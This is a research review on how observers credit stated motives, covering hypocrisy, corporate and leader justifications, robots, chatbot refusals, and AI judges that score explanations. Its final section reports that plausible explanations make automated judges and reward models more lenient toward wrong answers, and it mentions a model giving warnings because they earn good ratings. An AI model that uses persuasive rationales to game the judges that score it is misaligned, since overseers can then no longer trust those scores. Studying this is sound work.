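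Purer motives did not always bring more moral credit. Participants thought a blood donor who received a raffle ticket had purer motives than one who received a gift card, but they liked the two about equally (5.15 and 5.13). Companies rarely publish the odds of profiting from their good works. In a pilot study, 302 participants had to estimate those odds themselves, and those who thought a profit less likely also tended to think the motives purer. The correlation was modest (0.28), and the causation could run in either direction, since people who trust a company may assume that it is making a sacrifice.

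### When the agent has a bad record

Knowing about an agent's past can affect how observers judge a good deed, even if they do not suspect a bad motive. Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *Moral contamination*, tested this in nine studies. In several, a man named Leonard ran into a burning building to save a child's kitten. Participants read that he did so "without thinking and completely on impulse", which made a hidden plan unlikely. Some also read that he had raped and assaulted seven women.

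One of these studies asked 314 participants how morally good it was for Leonard to save the kitten. Those who knew nothing about him gave the act an average of 5.92 out of 7, and those who knew about his crimes gave it 5.37. When asked whether he had another motive, 96.9% of the first group and 84.3% of the second said no. When the researchers excluded everyone who suspected another motive, the difference in ratings shrank by about a quarter but remained significant. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from something other than suspicion.

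In a study with 1,512 participants, the worse a man's past behaviour, the less credit he received for giving a homeless man a penny, holding a door for an elderly woman or chasing a purse snatcher. A habit of talking in the theatre made no difference to any of these ratings. A bad record also did not significantly reduce credit for pulling a child out of the path of a car, but those ratings were so high that a small effect would be hard to see.

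Participants may have assumed that the researchers mentioned the man's past because they wanted it to affect their judgments. To test this, Protzko and Schooler told some of the 1,500 participants in another study that a computer had picked the fact at random. A man who had left his spouse after they lost their job still received slightly less credit for chasing the purse snatcher than a man described as having brown hair (6.08 against 6.28).

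Some participants suspected a hidden motive despite the wording. One wrote that the rapist who held the door was "only putting on a show", and another expected him to keep the purse. The researchers' questions about other motives may have missed some of these doubts. The researchers also found no sign that a good record excuses a bad act. Participants thought that shoving a child to the ground was just as immoral when the man volunteered at a homeless shelter, but only 206 people took part, divided among six versions of the story.

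### Do observers assume the worst?

Walmsley and O'Madagain argue in *The ‘Worst Motive’ Fallacy* that when an agent has several motives, people tend to assume that the worst one is the main one. They analysed 323 responses to four stories in which someone had one good motive and one bad one. In one story, a politician wanted to hire an unemployed computer engineer, partly to help him and partly so that he would send her opponent's supporters misleading messages about the date of the vote. When the engineer refused to send the messages, she could either give him ordinary maintenance work or hire a hacker to mislead the voters.

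Participants predicted what the politician would do and rated both motives from −10 (very bad) to +10 (very good). The worse they rated one motive compared with the other, the more likely they were to predict she would act on it (p = 0.04). They tended to say they would make the opposite choice themselves.

This is weak evidence of a fallacy. The stories have no correct answer, and a politician who has already planned to deceive voters has shown she is willing to do something most people would not, so it may be quite reasonable to predict that she will try again. The researchers consider the objection that mentioning a bad motive could prejudice participants against her, and reply that this is the bias they wanted to find. But because the story included the bad motive, the experiment does not show whether observers imagine bad motives without evidence.

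Other results suggest observers often do not assume an ulterior motive. Almost everyone who knew nothing about Leonard believed he simply wanted to save the kitten, although the description of his impulse encouraged that answer. The generous woman in Kraft-Todd and colleagues' work lost credit only when participants read that she had an audience, so they do not seem to have assumed by default that she was showing off.

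Companies may not get the same benefit of the doubt. Silver and Silverman asked 449 participants about a large bank investing in poor urban areas. When the description did not mention profit, participants rated the purity of the bank's motives 2.96 out of 7. That was close to the rating when a profit was certain (2.68) and below the rating when it was uncertain (3.50). Participants probably assumed that a bank would not invest without expecting a return.

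Trust in individuals may not last, either. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro cite earlier research in which people who thought more about good deeds came to see them as selfish. An observer's starting assumption therefore depends on who is acting and how much the observer has already thought about possible ulterior motives.

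## What happens when the statement and the private motive differ

Agents often state their motives. A politician says she backs a policy because it is just, or a company says it cut pollution out of concern for the environment. Either may have had another reason, which observers may later discover. Many experiments give observers only the stated motive, but a few also reveal a private motive, a broken promise or an action that contradicts the statement.

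### How far people believe a stated motive

*Corporate Intent* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes an experiment that paired the same corporate act with different statements from the CEO. When the CEO claimed to care about the public good, 68% of respondents said the firm's main goal was to reduce pollution, compared with 30% when the CEO gave no motive and 12% when the CEO put profits first. The statement influenced many respondents' judgments, but about a third of those who heard the public-good claim did not accept it.

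The kind of reason people give also affects how observers judge them. The psychologists Tamar Kreps and Benoît Monin showed participants opinions on policy from politicians, business leaders and ordinary people. Some speakers appealed to rights and duties, some to costs and benefits, and some gave no reason. As Kreps explained for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, speakers who appealed to rights and duties seemed more authentic and more committed to their views than those who cited costs and benefits. Speakers who cited costs and benefits also seemed to have less moral conviction than those who gave no reason.

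One of these studies used lines from State of the Union addresses. In one, the president proposed letting people aged 55 to 65 buy into Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme, for their peace of mind. In another, the president spoke of the dignity of all work. Participants thought the Medicare line had less of a moral basis, although it is about helping people. Observers in Kraft-Todd and colleagues' experiments grouped a wish to benefit others with the other principled motives, but such a wish apparently sounds less principled than talk of rights when a speaker offers it as an argument. Kreps and Monin suspect that listeners think a moral stance reveals a speaker's core values, which they expect to last.

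### Leaders who give moral reasons

Van Zant and Moore (2015), in *Leaders’ Use of Moral Justifications Increases Policy Support*, tested whether moral reasons also win support for a leader's proposals. The Association for Psychological Science's *It’s the right thing to do* describes an experiment in which volunteers read six proposals, three from public life and three from business, with randomly assigned moral or practical justifications. For example, the moral justification for a new retirement planning agency was that it would let retirees live in comfort and dignity, and the practical one was that it would stop them from draining public funds.

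In another experiment, 252 participants read about a CEO who wanted to give employees free healthy meals. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *CEOs Perceived as Moral Rally More Support*, the CEO hoped either to improve their well-being or to get them to work longer hours and take fewer sick days. In both experiments, participants supported the policy more when its justification was moral. They also thought better of the leader's character, which statistically accounted for the extra support.

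The two justifications promise different things, however. Someone who would rather see employees healthy than working late could prefer the well-being version without forming any view of the CEO. Van Zant and Moore avoided part of this problem in their third experiment by specifying the CEO's character. They told 251 participants that a CEO who planned to hire full-time chefs was either kind, compassionate and caring or inconsiderate, cruel and neglectful. Participants supported the kind CEO's plan more, whichever justification came with it. This fits the idea that a moral justification works mainly as evidence of character, which people need less when they already know what the leader is like.

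The second experiment comes closest to separating the statement from the reason. It compared the effects of a leader's public stance and private motives. Participants' views of the private motives influenced their support for the policy more than the public stance did. In the invented table of shopkeepers, this would mean that the columns differ more than the rows.

That ranking does not show how much the public stance matters, since it would hold whether the stance had almost as much influence as the private motive or none at all. It also does not show whether a hypocritical leader does worse than an openly practical one. Support for a policy is also an imperfect measure of moral credit, because people may back a useful plan from someone they do not admire.

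Moral reasons do not always win more support. Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, describes an experiment in which 170 adults imagined being supervisors at a manufacturing company. When an employee suggested a green technology, they found the economic case for it more persuasive than the moral one. Mayer, one of the researchers, thinks participants may have believed that managers should always consider profit. If so, a good impression of the employee's character would not have made the proposal more persuasive.

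### Condemning what one does

People can also claim to be principled without mentioning themselves. Someone who condemns cheating implies that they do not cheat. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) argues that people dislike hypocrites because this implication is false, not simply because their words and deeds are inconsistent.

In the first study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, 619 participants each read four stories, about doping on a track team, cheating in a chemistry exam, missing a deadline on a team project and infidelity in a hiking club. Either the main character or someone else condemned the misconduct, and some versions also revealed how the main character had behaved. Condemning the misconduct made the main character seem more trustworthy and likeable, but only when participants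 weren't told how the character had behaved.

In the second study, condemning a bad act improved a character's reputation more than denying having done it, but a condemnation that turned out to be hypocritical also did more damage. In the third study, participants thought less of someone who illegally downloaded music and condemned the practice than of someone who downloaded it and denied doing so, even though the denial was a lie and the condemnation could have been sincere.

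The fourth study introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemned a type of behaviour but admitted that they sometimes engaged in it. Participants thought no worse of them than of people who did the same thing and said nothing about it. The admission helped even though these people still fell short of their stated values, which suggests that inconsistency was not the problem. In the fifth study, hypocrites admitted to a different and equally serious failing, and participants did not forgive them. A general show of humility was therefore not enough, and the admission had to correct the false impression that the condemnation had created.

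People may use "hypocrisy" to mean more than false signalling. O'Connor, Effron and Lucas (2020), in *Moral cleansing as hypocrisy*, apply the word to private acts of charity that make people feel better about themselves than they deserve. A private act sends no signal to anyone else, so the objection in this case must be to the undeserved benefit.

Observers sometimes doubt that condemnation is sincere. In *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017) ran online experiments about college students discussing alcohol on campus. They argue that condemnation arouses suspicion when the speaker volunteers it and people also have reason to fear an accusation, because everyone knows that there are hidden offenders and that accusations are likely to stick. A student who is asked for an opinion can hardly avoid answering, since silence would look like approval. But a student who interrupts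 a conversation to criticise a drinker could have said nothing, so the audience wonders why they spoke. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan found that audiences thought the critic sincere when someone had asked, and became suspicious when both conditions held.

Blaming hypocrites may help to keep moral claims believable. University at Buffalo's *New theory explains moral reaction to hypocrisy* (2025) describes a game-theory model by Schaefer and Jeffers, in which two people like to cooperate but one of them might not follow the norm. If the blame for a false signal is severe enough, the model has an equilibrium in which people send honest signals. As an invented example, suppose that a person gains 10 points of esteem from a false claim to principle if it goes undetected, and that one false claim in five is detected. The average gain is 8 points (0.8 × 10), so the person must lose more than 40 points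 when detected (0.2 × 40 = 8) for false claims to leave them worse off on average.

However, people can lose more trust through candour than through hypocrisy. Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, ran six studies with 3,545 participants, comparing people who said that lying is never acceptable with people who said that it sometimes is. Among those who then lied, participants trusted the hypocrites more, although the others had described their own behaviour accurately. Local government officials across the United States expected their constituents to react this way, according to a survey that the researchers reported for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

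This finding can be reconciled with that of Jordan and colleagues because the two teams studied different admissions. Jordan and colleagues' honest hypocrite says that the act is wrong and admits to doing it anyway. Huppert and colleagues' candid liar says that lying is sometimes fine, which gives listeners a reason to expect more of it. A liar who has endorsed absolute honesty has named a standard that might restrain them next time. Observers may therefore still give some credit for a stated principle after seeing the speaker break it, if the alternative is someone who claims no such principle.

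### Broken promises and changed minds

Van Zant and Moore's last experiment also suggests that a moral statement can still help a leader who fails to act on it. A CEO promised employees a pay rise, either because it was fair to recognise their talent and dedication or because better pay would keep them productive and loyal. All participants then read that unexpected economic difficulties had made the rise impossible. They were less outraged when the CEO had appealed to fairness.

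Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017) appear to have found the opposite. Fradera (2018), in *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance*, describes one of their fifteen studies, in which nearly 800 people read about a member of the US Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. Some politicians gave a moral reason, such as justice, and others a practical one, such as the cost of changing government systems. Participants rated the politician before and after learning that he or she had switched sides. After the switch, politicians who had first given a moral reason seemed more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than those who had given a practical one.

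Participants who agreed with the new position were only slightly more forgiving. The philosopher Kyle Fritz, in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, gives the results for the whole series, which also included business leaders.

| Judgement of leaders who abandoned a moral position | Studies with a significant effect | Studies in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|
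| More hypocritical | 11 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Less effective | 5 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Less worthy of support | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The evidence is strongest for hypocrisy and weaker for the practical drawbacks. Fradera reports that a meta-analysis of nearly 6,000 participants supported the main findings, with modest effects.

The two sets of results are compatible because the leaders failed in different ways. The CEO cancelled the pay rise because of events, without saying that it had stopped being fair, so participants had no new reason to doubt the original motive. The politician gave up the position itself, and participants could wonder whether the earlier conviction had been real. Kreps and her colleagues found some support for this distinction. Brooke Adams reports for the University of Utah that people were less likely to judge leaders negatively if the leaders tied the change to a transformative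 personal experience or, to a lesser extent, to circumstances beyond their control.

Surprise may also contribute. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprising Role of … Surprise … in Hypocrisy* (2023) reports that Teeny, Lanzalotta and Petty found that acting against one's moral position seems especially hypocritical partly because people do not expect it. An economic crisis makes a cancelled pay rise much less surprising. The researchers also measured different reactions, since Van Zant and Moore asked about outrage, and people can think a leader is a hypocrite without being outraged.

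Fritz objects that a sincere change of mind is not hypocritical. He imagines a woman who thinks factory farming is acceptable, takes an ethics course, learns how the animals suffer and becomes a vegan. Her views are inconsistent over time, but she is not pretending or claiming an unfair exception for herself. To call someone a hypocrite, we need to know what they believe as well as what they say and do. Fritz compares three priests who serve their villages in exactly the same way. One believes in God, another has lost his faith but carries on out of compassion for his parishioners, and the third, the only clear hypocrite, has lost his faith and carries on out of complacency or to protect himself.

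On this view, the experiments leave out much of what people use to tell a convert from an opportunist. In one by Doherty, Dowling and Miller, participants learned that a state representative had changed positions on abortion but not why. Kreps and her colleagues did supply reasons, but participants still saw hypocrisy. Their politician might explain, for example, that justice now required opposing the death penalty because courts can never rule out executing an innocent person. Fritz replies that a few lines of text cannot show a politician's face, voice or conduct over time, so participants could not tell whether the politician spoke with feeling or had started to live differently.

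This is a fair criticism of any claim that leaders always look like hypocrites when they change their minds. But more information may not make observers more accurate. Fritz accepts that a speaker's face and tone do not always reveal a lie, and his three priests look the same to their parishioners. A practised politician may look more sincere than an awkward but genuine convert. Politicians also often have something to gain by changing their minds. Fritz mentions Kirsten Gillibrand, whose National Rifle Association rating fell from perfect in the House of Representatives to an F within about a year of her move to the Senate. She may have been sincere, but her critics could easily attribute the change to political gain.

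The one encouraging result in the series fits Fritz's argument. Fradera reports that when a politician changed their mind after a transformative event, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row, participants still thought the politician hypocritical but also more courageous.

### Companies that admit their own interest

Companies usually gain something from their good works, so an entirely selfless explanation invites doubt. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Perception of Deception* describes Forehand and Grier's surveys of 160 students about companies' declared motives. The students suspected deceit only when they heard about a company's altruistic goals but not its profit-seeking ones. Grier says consumers object to this apparent deception, not to the use of good works as a business tactic. Coppock concludes that a company that benefits may do best to say so.

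Because the company obviously benefited, its claim to be acting selflessly was hard to believe. Admitting the benefit removed the impression that it was hiding something. This admission resembles the honest hypocrite's, although a company that profits from a good deed has done nothing wrong.

Admitting self-interest does not make it attractive. In what appears to be the same 2026 experiment on corporate intent, Enterprise Engagement Alliance reports that investors paid about 7 cents more per share, roughly 3% of the stock's cash value, when executives expressed concern for the public good, and marked the shares down when executives said they wanted only profit. The motive affected neither the cash flows nor the environmental results. A company therefore has a financial reason to claim a public-spirited motive and, if its own benefit is obvious, a reason to admit that too. The safest statement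 may be that it wanted both, which will often be true.

### Credit after exposure

Observers seem to keep giving credit for a stated principle as long as they can still believe it, even if the agent has failed to act on it. The CEO who cancelled the pay rise retained some goodwill. When observers learned that an agent had done the very thing the agent condemned, they stopped giving credit for the condemnation, and could judge the hypocrite more harshly than an ordinary liar. But these results do not measure how much credit remains when observers learn only that the stated motive was false, because hypocrites in such studies have usually also done something wrong.

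A shopkeeper who gives correct change to attract business, but says he does it because cheating is wrong, has misdescribed his motive but has not cheated anyone. Observers who find this out might forgive him more readily than a man who condemns cheating and cheats. Van Zant and Moore's second experiment is the closest to this case, but it concerns support for a leader's policy, not moral credit for a good deed.

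The kind of hypocrisy may matter too. Fritz distinguishes "clear-eyed" hypocrites, who only pretend to care about a norm, from "exception-seeking" ones, who care about it but think they are justified in breaking it. Jordan and colleagues' theory suggests that observers would resent any false signal that brings undeserved credit, perhaps even one from a shopkeeper who had deceived himself.

The opposite mismatch has had even less attention. A manager might raise wages because she thinks it is fair, but tell her shareholders she is doing it to reduce staff turnover. If the shareholders discovered her real reason, they might admire her for claiming less credit than she deserved, or distrust her for misleading them about why she was spending their money.

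## How people rate machines that give reasons

A chatbot that refuses to write a fake product review may add that deceiving shoppers is wrong. Observers tend to credit a person for giving a reason like this as long as they can believe it. With a machine, they may also doubt that it has any motives. Most researchers who have studied how people respond to robots and language models that give reasons measured approval of an answer or willingness to use a product, not moral credit.

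### Robots that justify what they did

*Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, describes earlier studies of dilemmas in which an agent can save several lives only by sacrificing one. Americans in those studies blamed a robot more than a human for failing to intervene.

A robot that works among people will sometimes have to break one norm to keep another, and some of those people will disapprove. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* describes three experiments (3,596 participants in total) on what such a robot can usefully say. The researchers distinguish an explanation, which gives the reason for the act, from a justification, which also names the norms and values the act upheld. In an invented example, a hospital robot closes a patient's door although the staff want doors left open. The robot could explain that the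 patient asked it to, or justify the act by adding that patients have a right to privacy.

Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than explanations did, even when participants morally disagreed with the robot's action. The researchers conclude that people can blame a robot for a particular act and still consider it generally capable of making trustworthy decisions.

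This resembles the effect of moral justifications on support for human leaders, and it is the best evidence that a machine also benefits from citing values. But the robot had broken a norm, so the justification only reduced its loss of approval. A robot that did something plainly good might gain nothing by citing a value. A justification also contains more information than an explanation. Someone who had not considered the patient's privacy might approve more of closing the door after hearing about it, without forming any view of the robot's motives. The result for people who disagreed with the act suggests that this probably does not explain the whole effect, although they may have disagreed less strongly after hearing the justification. The experiments also did not compare true statements with false ones, so they do not show whether people would still give credit for a value that had played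 no part in the robot's decision.

A machine's words also seem to help less when it keeps failing. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) summarises studies of how robots can win back trust, for example by apologising, explaining or promising to do better. After three violations, none of the strategies tested fully restored people's belief in the robot's ability or integrity. After an apology, denial or promise, people also saw a human-like robot as having less integrity than a machine-like one.

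### Reasons a machine could not have

Observers can reject a machine's reason because it does not suit a machine. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, asked Americans to imagine that a stranger, either a person or a small humanoid robot, offered them a cookie on a walk. In some versions, the stranger also offered them $2 to eat it. In every version, the stranger explained that the cookies were left over from a meal with friends.

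The 292 participants in the analysis rated how plausible it was that the stranger had just eaten cookies with friends. They gave a human stranger 5.45 out of 7 and a robot 2.75. The less plausible they found it, the more they suspected bad intentions, the less they trusted the stranger and the less likely they were to accept the cookie. The effect on suspicion was stronger when the offer included money, which already seemed too generous.

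The researchers measured plausibility instead of varying it, and asked about it only after participants had decided whether to eat the cookie and rated the stranger's intentions. Participants who already distrusted the stranger may have been more likely to call the story implausible. A stronger test would have the same robot give some participants a believable reason and others an unbelievable one.

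Even so, the result suggests a problem for machines that claim principled motives, since a chatbot that says it cares about honesty may sound to some people like a robot that says it has eaten with friends. The robot in the justification experiments may have avoided this problem, because people can agree that privacy matters without believing that the robot cares about it.

### Arguments for an answer

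Language models often give reasons for their statements rather than their actions. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested how such reasons affect people's ratings of answers to everyday questions. One question asked where someone without a car could listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was a bedroom. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a short rationale for each answer (a bedroom is private and quiet) and another against it (people often share bedrooms).

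The researchers used 100 questions, half about social situations and half about general common sense, each with one right and one wrong answer. They collected 3,000 ratings from people who saw a supporting rationale, an opposing one, or both. The scale ran from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

| Answer | No rationale | Supporting rationale | Opposing rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, social questions | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 |
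| Wrong, general questions | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 |
| Right, social questions | 4.10 | 3.84 | 2.72 |
| Right, general questions | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 |

Supporting rationales raised ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point but lowered ratings of right answers. Palta and colleagues suggest explaining this with the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should say no more than they need to. If someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, listeners may conclude that it is only plausible.

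The ratings without a rationale came from an earlier study, so some of these changes could reflect differences between the two groups of raters. If the newer group avoided the ends of the scale, ratings would rise for wrong answers and fall for right ones. Comparing ratings given with supporting and opposing rationales avoids this problem, because the researchers collected both sets themselves. People rated wrong answers 0.96 points higher on social questions and 0.90 points higher on general ones when the rationale supported the answer than when it opposed it. The rationales clearly influenced them, but the drop in ratings for right answers is less certain.

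The raters were judging whether an answer was likely to be true, not giving the model moral credit. A good argument is relevant to that judgment whatever the model's reason for giving it. GPT-4o wrote rationales for and against every answer because the researchers asked it to, so raters couldn't learn from them why a model had chosen an answer. A principled motive earns moral credit only if observers think it moved the agent, and these rationales offered normative reasons, not motivating ones. The study does show that fluent reasons can make a bad answer look better, which could distort any rating that combines the quality of a response with the merits of the model.

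### Moral advice without the argument

An experiment on moral advice suggests that arguments can matter less than this. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Before answering, participants read advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five, which ChatGPT had written in December 2022, soon after its release. The researchers gave some participants only the recommendation, without the argument, and told some that the advice came from a moral adviser instead of ChatGPT. They ran the experiment in May 2023 and analysed answers from the 1,269 people who correctly recalled both the source and the advice. The table shows how many thought it right to push the stranger.

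| Source and advice | With argument | Without argument |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, in favour | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT, against | 27% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, in favour | 75% | 78% |
| Moral adviser, against | 18% | 19% |

ChatGPT's advice shifted the result by 43 percentage points with an argument (70 − 27) and by 54 points without one (77 − 23). Removing the argument made no statistically significant difference in any of the four rows. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any advice that helps them escape it and may find reasons for their choice afterwards.

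The argument may still have affected what people thought of the adviser. Participants who had followed ChatGPT's advice rated its moral authority 2.79 on a scale from 0 to 6 when it gave an argument and 2.29 when it did not. They also found the advice more plausible with an argument (4.31 against 3.49). The moral adviser's ratings differed in the same direction. These comparisons leave out everyone who rejected the advice, so they are weaker evidence than the table. But the choice of measure matters, because a reason could improve an adviser's standing without making anyone more likely to follow the advice.

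The experiment used one famous dilemma and an early chatbot, so people may respond differently to today's models or to questions about their own lives. ChatGPT's argument was also about the stranger and the five people on the track, not about its own motives.

### What people see in a refusal

A model that refuses a request has its own conduct to explain, and the refusal might look principled because the model gives up a chance to please the user. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 Americans each read 18 answers from an AI system. Some answers were true and others false, and for most participants either two or four were refusals. Some refusals came with a reason, either that the system had found too little information or that it had found conflicting information.

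When two answers were refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When four were refusals, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Participants were much more satisfied with false answers, which scored about 3, even though they rated them less accurate than true ones. Giving reasons did not improve participants' overall rating of the system, which covered qualities such as trustworthiness and competence.

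Afterwards, participants rated their agreement that an AI system's refusal to answer is a sign of integrity. The average was 3.03, almost exactly the midpoint of the five-point scale. Opinion was probably divided, with some people seeing integrity in refusals and others seeing none, because the standard deviation was 1.31, close to the 1.41 expected if equal numbers chose each option. The question was about AI systems in general, and the reasons in the experiment concerned missing or conflicting information, so a refusal on moral grounds might have produced a different result. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work by Pasch in which users rated refusals on ethical grounds well below ordinary responses, but those users also went without an answer.

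*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied requests that could be harmless or harmful depending on the user's purpose. For example, someone might ask for classic jokes to put in a humorous book or to adapt into insults. In the study, 480 people imagined having assigned purposes like these, and each rated eight responses on qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and how well the model had handled the ethics of the request. The responses included full answers, flat refusals, refusals with a reason, offers of something related, and "partial compliance", which meant a vague answer that seemed cooperative, with no mention of anything being withheld.

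People reacted worst to flat refusals. Giving a reason helped, especially with perceived transparency, but partial compliance did better, lowering every positive rating by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. People therefore preferred a concealed refusal to an open one with a reason, though they may simply have valued the general information that came with partial compliance. Any credit they gave for openly stated reasons did not make up for getting less help.

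Comparing a refusal without a reason to one with a reason nearly isolates the effect of the stated reason, because the model refuses either way. But GPT-4o wrote each response separately, so the responses also differed in wording and other content. The reasons varied between requests, and Zheng and colleagues did not compare principled reasons with self-interested ones.

### Machines without ulterior motives

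A machine may have an advantage over a person who claims to act on principle, because people find it harder to imagine what the machine stands to gain. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies comparing an AI system with a human in the job of making sure a company followed ethical rules. In the third study, 299 people read about a bank and rated the ulterior motives of the agent enforcing the rules at 3.02 out of 7 if it was an AI and 4.36 if it was a human. Ratings that combined how appropriate the agent's actions seemed with participants' willingness to bank there were also higher for the AI (5.24 against 4.21). In the researchers' analysis, the difference in perceived motives statistically accounted for part of the preference for the AI.

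The comparison was not quite fair to the human. Participants read that the company paid its executives according to its profits, and in the early studies the human enforcing the rules was an executive. Unlike the AI, the human therefore had a financial reason to overlook violations. Kelley's discounting principle alone would predict more suspicion of the human. Participants might have rated an outside inspector on a fixed salary as highly as the AI.

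The fourth study, with 601 participants, found that people can suspect an AI of ulterior motives too. Reading that the agent had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines raised ratings of ulterior motives from 2.89 to 4.84 for the AI and from 3.64 to 5.34 for the human. The researchers expected this information to remove the AI's advantage in willingness to buy the company's shoes, but the advantage barely changed, from 0.32 points to 0.30. Participants still thought the human had stronger ulterior motives when both had the same bad record, so the study can't show whether perceived motives cause the preference for the AI.

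In the fifth study, 302 people used a slider from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI) to show which would produce more ethical results. The average was 46.89 when the job was to apply existing rules and 34.47 when it was to decide what the rules should be. The first average is close enough to 50 that its slight lean towards the human could be chance. When asked to explain their choice, 35% of people judging the rule-applying job mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those judging the rule-making job. More people said that moral decisions need a human when judging rule-making (52%) than when judging rule-applying (33%).

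These studies mostly measured preferences about companies, not credit for the AI. Observers may also believe that a machine has no selfish motive without believing that it has a principled one. They may think that a rule-checking program, like a smoke alarm, has no motives at all. In Kraft-Todd and colleagues' experiments, public virtue seemed to lose credit mainly because observers saw it as less principled. If people judge machines the same way, a lack of ulterior motives could make an AI seem safe to rely on without earning it much moral credit.

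### The missing experiment

A limited search found no experiment that keeps a model's response fixed and varies only the principled motive stated with it, though one may exist. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run. For example, a user could ask a chatbot whether a business plan is ready to show to a bank, and the chatbot could reply that the sales forecast is too optimistic. Every participant would read the same reply, followed by a randomly assigned sentence giving the chatbot's motive.

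| Version | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| No motive | None |
| Extra information | Banks usually look closely at the sales forecast. |
| Principled motive | I told you this because I think people deserve honesty. |
| Self-interested motive | I told you this because honest answers earn me better ratings. |

The version with extra information tests whether people simply prefer longer replies. The self-interested version tests whether any stated motive has the same effect, or only a principled one. Participants would rate the usefulness of the advice separately from the chatbot's character and their trust in its honesty. If the principled sentence raised ratings of character but not of usefulness, that would be good evidence of moral credit. If it raised both equally, participants might just have liked the reply more.

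Participants should also rate how believable the added sentence was and say whether they think a chatbot can have motives. If the principled sentence had no effect, these answers would help show whether people disbelieved this particular claim or would disbelieve any such claim from a machine. Other participants would read the same replies believing that a human adviser had written them, to test whether the pattern seen with humans carries over to chatbots.

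The study would need about 390 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a small effect, a fifth of a standard deviation. With four versions for each of the two advisers, that makes a little over 3,100 people, fewer than took part in the robot justification experiments. Testing whether the effect of the principled sentence differs by a fifth of a standard deviation between the chatbot and the human would take twice as many. The researchers should also repeat the test with many different replies, since a result from one business plan might depend on its details.

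A further version could also reveal the chatbot's actual reason, as in the hypothetical shopkeeper experiment. Some participants would learn that the chatbot had warned the user in order to earn better ratings, and others that ratings had played no part.

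## How automated judges score explanations, and what those scores train

An automated judge receives the user's request, a chatbot's response and usually instructions for scoring it. The judge returns a score, a label such as "probably correct", a choice between two responses or a written critique. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) reviews reward models, the judges whose scores developers use to train other models.

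The judge cannot see the actual reason behind a response. Suppose two chatbots give the same reply, word for word, warning a user that a sales forecast is too optimistic and adding that people deserve honesty. One gives the warning because its training made it honest, and the other because warnings have earned it good ratings. The judge has no basis for scoring the two replies differently.

### Explanations make judges more lenient

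*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how an explanation changes the verdict when the answer stays the same. The researchers gave 14 AI judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. The judges labelled each answer definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct, and the first two labels counted as rejections. The main set contained 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. Each judge saw every answer alone and with several kinds of explanation.

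| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning written along with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Judges rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plain justification, about the same drop as with a deliberately persuasive argument. They also rejected fewer right answers, so the change is hard to see in their overall accuracy, which fell from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%.

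The researchers used signal detection theory to find out whether the judges had become worse at telling right from wrong or just more willing to accept. The theory describes a judge with two numbers. Discriminability measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, and the criterion measures how strict it is. Both use z, which converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve:

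- discriminability = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)
- criterion = half of [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

In the table's averages, a plain justification lowers the criterion, where lower means more lenient, from −0.46 to −0.84, while discriminability rises only from 0.54 to 0.61. When Cai and colleagues calculated both measures separately for each judge, they found a clear average drop of 0.39 in the criterion and no clear change in discriminability. If the explanations had given the judges useful evidence, discriminability should have risen, but the judges mostly became easier to satisfy.

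Explanations had this effect only when they supported the particular answer. Generic explanations that did not address the question made judges slightly stricter, and explanations taken from a different question made them much stricter. Even when a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without seeing an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% with generic text.

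Being able to answer a question only partly protected the judges from persuasive explanations. On 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly themselves, but persuasive explanations lowered their rejection rate for wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

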